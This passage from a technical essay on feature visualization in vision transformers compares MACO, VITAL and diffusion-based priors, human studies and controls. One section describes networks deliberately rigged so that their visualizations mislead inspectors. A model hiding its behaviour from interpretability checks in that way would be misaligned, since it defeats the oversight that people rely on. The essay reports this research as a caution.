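But sparsity alone doesn't make a neuron a good target. The register neurons described earlier fire strongly at only a few patches but don't seem to represent any visual concept. It would be useful to know how often ordinary ViT neurons fire. Measuring this requires only a set of photographs and a threshold, such as the 0.5 that Ghiasi and colleagues used in their masking test.

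### Can a privileged neuron still mix features?

The obvious objection to this argument is that a feed-forward neuron can still respond to several unrelated features. One convolutional unit responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, even though its layer applied a nonlinearity to each unit separately. Such a nonlinearity fixes the axes, but superposition can still force features to share a neuron.

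De Varda and colleagues answer that an axis can respond to several things and still prefer them in a way that a random combination of units would not. They also distinguish between an axis that recurs across models and one that matches a feature people recognize, and either can be true without the other. A polysemantic neuron might recur in every copy of a network, which would make it privileged but no easier to describe.

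For activation maximization, how many features share an axis probably matters more than whether the axis has only one. In the earlier calculation, a blend of $k$ equally weighted features beats a single feature by a factor of $\sqrt k$, which is about 1.7 for a neuron with three features and almost 20 for the coordinate with 384. When the advantage is small, the starting noise and the image prior may steer the ascent toward one recognizable thing. The image would then be legible but show only part of what the neuron responds to, like the disco ball produced by the music neuron.

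### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The table lists four comparisons and what each explanation would predict if it were the main cause.

| Comparison | Width | Privileged axes | Sparse firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same neurons before and after GELU | No difference | No difference | Clearer after GELU, if it works through the ascent |
| Neurons against random mixtures of neurons | No difference | Neurons clearer | Neurons clearer |
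| Hidden layers of different widths | Wider much clearer | All fairly legible | Depends on firing rates |
| Rarely and often active neurons in one layer | No difference | Little difference, unless some are always on | Rarely active clearer |

Comparing activations before and after GELU is easiest, because it changes one line of code. The neurons in Ottlik's slides seem to come from before GELU, and optimizing across all patches still gave textures and faces. This is only a hint about the result, because Ottlik used a different model and recipe from Ghiasi and colleagues, so the two sets of images can't be compared fairly.

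Rotating the hidden layer doesn't require changing the network either. A researcher can leave the weights alone and maximize

$$a_q(x) = \sum_p q \cdot \mathrm{GELU}(u_p(x)),$$

where $q$ is a random direction in the 3,072-dimensional hidden space. The width, the depth and the tokens all stay the same. It would be sensible to divide each neuron by its standard deviation first, or a few highly variable neurons could dominate the mixture.

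If random mixtures of neurons gave noise, the layer's width could not be the main reason for the legible images. To test whether the reason is the neurons' original axes or their sparse firing, one could then mix neurons in pairs. A mixture of two neurons that fire on mostly the same patches is still usually off, while a mixture of two that fire on different patches is active about twice as often as either neuron alone. If both kinds of pair gave equally confused images, the loss of the original axes would be the more likely cause. The two kinds of pair would need to be matched for how similar their neurons' features are, since neurons that fire together may represent related things.

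Testing the effect of width properly requires training. ViT-B/16 uses an expansion ratio of four, so its hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream. Versions with ratios of one, two, four and eight would have hidden layers of 768, 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 neurons, with the stream fixed at 768. At a ratio of one, there would be as many neurons as residual coordinates, but only the neurons would have GELU. If the neurons still gave clearly better images, width could not explain the gap. The narrower networks would probably be less accurate, so it would also help to compare checkpoints with similar accuracy.

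Another test takes less compute and needs neither training nor GELU. It uses only the normalized input to the feed-forward layer and maximizes $w \cdot h_p$ for three kinds of $w$: a single coordinate axis, a random direction, and the learned weights $w_i$ of a neuron, all scaled to length one. Every target then comes from the same 768 numbers at the same depth. If the coordinate axes did no better than random directions while the learned weights gave recognizable images, the failures in the residual stream would come from the choice of direction and not from a narrow space, because all three directions lie in the same space.

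## Does a better image prior make the choice of component matter less?

In the explanations so far, whether an image is legible depends on the target. It may instead depend on the search, because a weak image prior allows high-frequency noise whatever the target is. If that is the main problem, queries, keys and residual coordinates might look as clear as feed-forward neurons under a stronger prior.

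Class logits lend this idea some support because they clearly mean something. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues to make ten images for each of a ViT's 1,000 class logits. On average, these images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, so a noisy image doesn't prove that its target is meaningless. The researchers did not see this excess in LeNet or VGG, two older convolutional networks.

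But freedom in the search can't by itself explain why Ghiasi and colleagues got noise from only some parts of the network, since they used the same method for every part. Both explanations could be right if some targets need a stronger prior than others.

### Fixing the spectrum

The method that Fel and colleagues propose is called MACO, for magnitude constrained optimization. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude $r_k$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi_k$, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes and optimizes only the phases:

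$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image and $\tau$ is a random alteration. In practice:

1. Compute the average magnitude of each frequency over a large set of photographs. This has to happen only once.
2. Start from random phases and combine them with those magnitudes to form an image.
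3. Add uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the pixels, take a random crop that covers 25% of the image on average, and resize it.
4. Run the network on the crop, compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and update them. Repeat for 256 steps.

Phases determine whether the waves add up to a shape. If ten waves of height 1 all peak at the same point, they make a bright line of height 10. With random phases, the same ten waves typically reach only about 2.2 at any point, and the result looks like a cloudy texture.

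Fixing the magnitudes limits pixel noise directly. For a row of $N$ pixels whose ends join up,

$$\sum_n (x_{n+1} - x_n)^2 = \frac{4}{N}\sum_k \sin^2\!\Big(\frac{\pi k}{N}\Big)\, r_k^2.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the phases, so every image MACO can produce has the same total squared difference between neighboring pixels. The ascent therefore can't increase the activation by making the image rougher overall.

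MACO also has no penalty weight $\lambda$ to choose, which helps when comparing targets. Multiplying a target by ten doesn't change the best image, so the rescaling of queries and keys would no longer matter.

The constraint doesn't guarantee a natural image, though. Photographs contain some high-frequency energy, and an adversarial pattern can use that share. An average spectrum also imposes too much fine detail for a neuron that responds to clear sky and too little for one that responds to wire mesh. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

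### What MACO improved

Fel and colleagues scored only visualizations of class logits. Their plausibility score measures how far an image lies from photographs of its class in a network's intermediate layers, so a lower score is better. For a ViT, MACO scored 1,097 and the Fourier method 1,817. Other classifiers also recognized the MACO images more often, with the largest gap for EfficientNet (63% against 25%) and the smallest for MobileNet (48% against 37%).

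It is less clear that the fixed spectrum itself produces the improvement. On FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts several patch sizes, the researchers removed MACO's mask, which hides regions the optimization barely changed, then the crops, then the noise. With all three removed, the plausibility score worsened from 572 to 707, close to the 736 of the Fourier method without its own random alterations. On FID, another measure of realism where lower is better, the fixed spectrum alone scored 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without alterations. Most of the benefit seems to need the crops and noise as well.

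In the same test, removing these parts raised the class logit from 5.1 to 11.7, so the more natural images activated the class logit less strongly.

The human study tested whether the images help people predict a network's behavior. The analysis covers 174 participants. They saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square hiding a different part, and had to pick the copy that activated an output unit more. Some participants could consult MACO images for that unit, some had images from the Fourier method, and some had none.

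MACO images without the mask multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no images, while the Fourier images made no significant difference. The ViT's units were harder to predict than those of ResNet-50 or VGG16. So a better prior made the images more useful, but all the units were in the output layer, so we can't tell from this result whether the same prior would make images of a query coordinate useful.

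The paper shows MACO images for hidden channels in several blocks of a ViT and FlexiViT, but reports no scores for them. It also doesn't specify where in a block the channels lie, so they could be feed-forward neurons or coordinates of the residual stream.

### Matching activations instead of maximizing one

*VITAL* changes the objective itself. It looks for an image whose activations inside the network are distributed similarly to those of reference images. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class. For a hidden neuron, they are the image patches that activate the neuron most strongly, with no more than one from each photograph.

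For each channel, the method sorts the channel's values in each reference image and averages the sorted lists. It then matches the new image's values to these averages by rank. The loss is the mean squared difference between matched values, summed over channels and several layers.

Suppose a channel has four positions and the sorted reference values are 0, 0, 1 and 9, as they might be for one eye in an otherwise eyeless picture. The current image has values of 5, 6, 4 and 7, which suggests four faint eyes. Sorting pairs these values with targets of 0, 1, 0 and 9, so the loss is

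$$\frac{(5-0)^2 + (6-1)^2 + (4-0)^2 + (7-9)^2}{4} = 17.5.$$

To lower the loss, the optimizer has to strengthen one eye and weaken the other three. If it were maximizing the sum, strengthening all four would help, so sums over tokens favor repeated patterns.

Class images from MACO also tend to repeat their subject, even though a logit isn't summed over tokens. The crops are a likely cause. An image with one dog scores well only on the crops that include the dog, while an image full of dogs scores well on nearly all of them.

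Sorting discards the activations' positions, so *VITAL* can render the parts of an object correctly but arrange them wrongly. The paper's failures include a husky with an unrealistic structure and ViT-L/32 images that don't clearly show their target classes, such as scorpion and water snake.

### How good are the class images?

The next table gives results for two large ViTs. "Own network" is the share of images that the visualized network assigns to the intended class. The last column shows how well a separate CLIP model identifies that class. *VITAL* reports all the figures, including those for Plug-In Inversion, which supplied much of the recipe for feed-forward neurons.

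| Method | ViT-L/16, own network | ViT-L/32, own network | ViT-L/32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 25.30% | 17.03% | 10.30% |
| MACO | 44.33% | 24.87% | 17.53% |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100% | 100% | 38.47% |
| *VITAL* | 99.80% | 89.60% | 55.97% |

Plug-In Inversion gets 100% with ordinary activation maximization, so the gap between 99.80% and 44.33% is not decisive. How often a network recognizes its own images is also a poor measure of their quality. In a test on ResNet-50, adding 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set lowered CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images from 66.62% to 47.30%, though ResNet-50 still recognized 99.93% of them.

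Evaluation with CLIP is more independent, and it also ranks *VITAL* first, with Plug-In Inversion second and MACO well behind. The recipe behind the failed query and key images was therefore not especially weak by the standards of later work. This makes an outdated optimizer a less likely explanation for those failures, but it can't be ruled out, because a recipe that works well for logits may still work badly for queries.

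The results of a study with 58 participants also favored *VITAL*. Participants rated how well class images fitted a given word, rated how well images of hidden neurons fitted reference photographs, and described unlabeled class images in their own words. In the last task, the typical description was closer to the true class for *VITAL* than for the other methods, by more than 0.2 on a text-similarity scale. This is the most convincing result because participants had no label to guide them. The hidden-neuron task gives *VITAL* an advantage because it makes its images by imitating such photographs.

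The paper doesn't state which network the participants' images came from. The class tasks included DeepInversion, which doesn't work on ViTs, so those comparisons must have used a convolutional network. All the hidden-unit results with a named network come from ResNet-50. They include a second study, in which 42 participants predicted the behavior of hidden neurons correctly 95.24% of the time with *VITAL* and 88.89% with MACO. These results don't compare a transformer's feed-forward neurons with its other parts.

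### The price of reference photographs

For class images, *VITAL* normally uses the target only to choose its reference photographs, and the class logit doesn't appear in the loss. If two units had the same reference photographs, it would optimize toward the same image for both, even if one unit responded to dogs in the photographs and the other to the grass under them.

For hidden neurons, the method reduces this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target neuron. If a neuron responds to a bird's beak, the grass in its reference photographs should get little weight. The estimates come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a unit's activation backward through the network and divides it among earlier units. The paper leaves a version designed for transformers to future work.

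A method that relies on photographs as heavily as *VITAL* does can make the choice of component seem to matter less by hiding differences between components. Suppose the photographs that most strongly activate a query coordinate happen to include 50 similar ones. *VITAL* could turn them into a clear picture even if gradient ascent on that coordinate gives only noise. The picture would summarize the photographs well, but it would be weak evidence of what the coordinate responds to by itself.

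### Changing the prior and the target

One study from 2026 varies both factors, though not in a transformer. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into images over many small steps. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the diffusion model's estimate of how natural an image is and $\beta$ sets the influence of the activation. At each step, the method estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation there, and nudges the process in that direction.

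The researchers applied it to a convolutional DINOv3 network, mainly to latents from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but also to individual neurons. GPT-5.4 was given four images for each target and rated how clearly they showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. Each score below is an average over 100 randomly chosen targets.

| Target | MACO | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 2.09 | 2.90 |
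| Neurons | No score | 2.24 |

The choice of component still mattered under the stronger prior, EnergyDPS. With a success threshold of 2.5, 74% of latents passed but only 28% of neurons did. The choice of prior mattered about as much. Switching from MACO to EnergyDPS raised the score for latents by 0.81, while switching from neurons to latents under EnergyDPS raised it by 0.66. Four human raters also scored latents higher on average with EnergyDPS than with MACO (2.92 against 1.92), though one rater saw little difference.

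To answer this section's question, we would need the score missing from the table, which is the one for neurons under MACO. A score of 1.2 would mean that the stronger prior narrowed the gap between the targets, while 1.9 would mean that it widened the gap.

A learned prior also adds its own content to the images. For example, a diffusion model can add a plausible body to the image for a feature that responds only to fur. When Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on faces, an automatic image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They advise interpreting the images relative to the chosen prior.

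### Human studies of hidden units in transformers

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested hidden directions in transformers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the late patch tokens of six ViTs and chose latents that mattered for classification. For each latent, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it activated. They then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to activate or described the latent in words. The analysis covers 377 people.

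The clicks scored 86 for a supervised ViT-B and 71 for DINOv2, where 50 is chance, so people can evidently learn something about these directions. But they always saw the MACO image together with the photographs and heatmaps, so we can't tell from the study what the MACO image contributed. Every target was also a latent near the end of its network.

In the study, participants were most confident when describing the latents of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score for clicks. A set of images can therefore seem clear without letting people predict where the feature fires, which is another reason not to judge images by impression.

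In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied units from nine models, including feed-forward units from two ViTs. Participants had to pick which photograph activated a unit more, using either synthetic images or the unit's most activating photographs as a guide. The photographs were the more helpful guide in every model. The researchers avoided the recipe of Ghiasi and colleagues because one step seemed hard to justify, but they adopted that group's conclusion about which units to target and tested no other part of the ViTs. Their choice of units therefore rested on an informal comparison from 2022, and the other parts still have no scores from people.

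### When a clear image misleads

Even a legible image can misrepresent a unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks designed to produce misleading visualizations. They added a small circuit to one network that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image made by activation maximization. One unit still responds to feathers in photographs but responds to donuts during activation maximization, so its optimized image shows a donut. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

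A second trick needs no detector, because optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added components to a ResNet-50 that are inactive at ordinary activation levels but override the unit's normal response at higher ones. Optimizing an image for any of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same result, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change.

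Even ordinary networks, which contain no such traps, can process optimized images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made class images for Inception-V1, a convolutional network, and compared the activations they caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. They set the similarity between two photographs of the same class to 1, and between photographs of different classes to 0. The optimized images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their similarity to the photographs rose only in the last third.

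They advise using such images to form hypotheses and confirming those hypotheses by other means. A stronger prior may reduce the problem, but the check has to suit the method. *VITAL* is designed to match the activations of photographs in intermediate layers, so a high similarity there would partly result from the method itself.

### Checks for comparing targets

The most basic check is whether the ascent worked. Let $\mu$ be the target's average value over a set of photographs and $t$ its average over the 50 photographs that activate it most. A useful measure for the finished image $x^*$ is

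$$g = \frac{a(x^*) - \mu}{t - \mu}.$$

A value of 1 means the image activates the target as strongly as its top photographs do. Rescaling the target or adding a constant to it doesn't change $g$, so the measure allows comparisons between queries and feed-forward neurons.

Suppose a neuron's image has $g = 3$ and a query coordinate's image has $g = 0.4$. The query image may look bad because the optimizer failed, so it isn't yet evidence against the coordinate. A very high value is also a reason for caution, because the image is then far outside the network's normal operating range. It would be fairer to stop every ascent at the same value, such as $g = 1$. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they compared methods, tuning each one to roughly the activation of the top four photographs.

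A better image prior doesn't guarantee strong activation either. For 90 hidden neurons in ResNet-50, *VITAL* reports that a MACO image activated the neuron more strongly than one of its top 50 photographs only about 26% of the time, compared with 56% for VITAL's own images.

The next check is a blind test in which people see the optimized image and predict which new photographs activate the target. The test should include photographs that activate the target moderately strongly as well as the extremes. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones at the 99th percentile, performance with synthetic images fell almost to chance in both of the convolutional networks they tested. For early layers, the test should use cropped patches instead of whole photographs, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does.

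Each kind of target also needs its own baseline. Colin and colleagues repeated the choice between two photographs after replacing the top photographs in the guide with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, partly because they could still rule out wrong answers. Subtracting these baselines reversed the original ranking of the two networks. It could also reverse a ranking of neurons and queries.

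The last check is to optimize an image for a random direction at the same site, with the same prior and to the same value of $g$. This shows how legible the prior makes images of an arbitrary target. The check matters more as priors improve, because a diffusion model will produce something like a photograph for almost any direction. Raters should therefore see several images per target, made from different starting noise, and judge whether the images share anything specific.

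With these controls, one could test feed-forward neurons and query coordinates under both a weak and a strong prior. If the strong prior made the query images legible but images for random directions at the same site still showed no shared pattern, the optimizer would have been the main obstacle. If the images for random directions improved just as much, the content would probably be coming from the prior.
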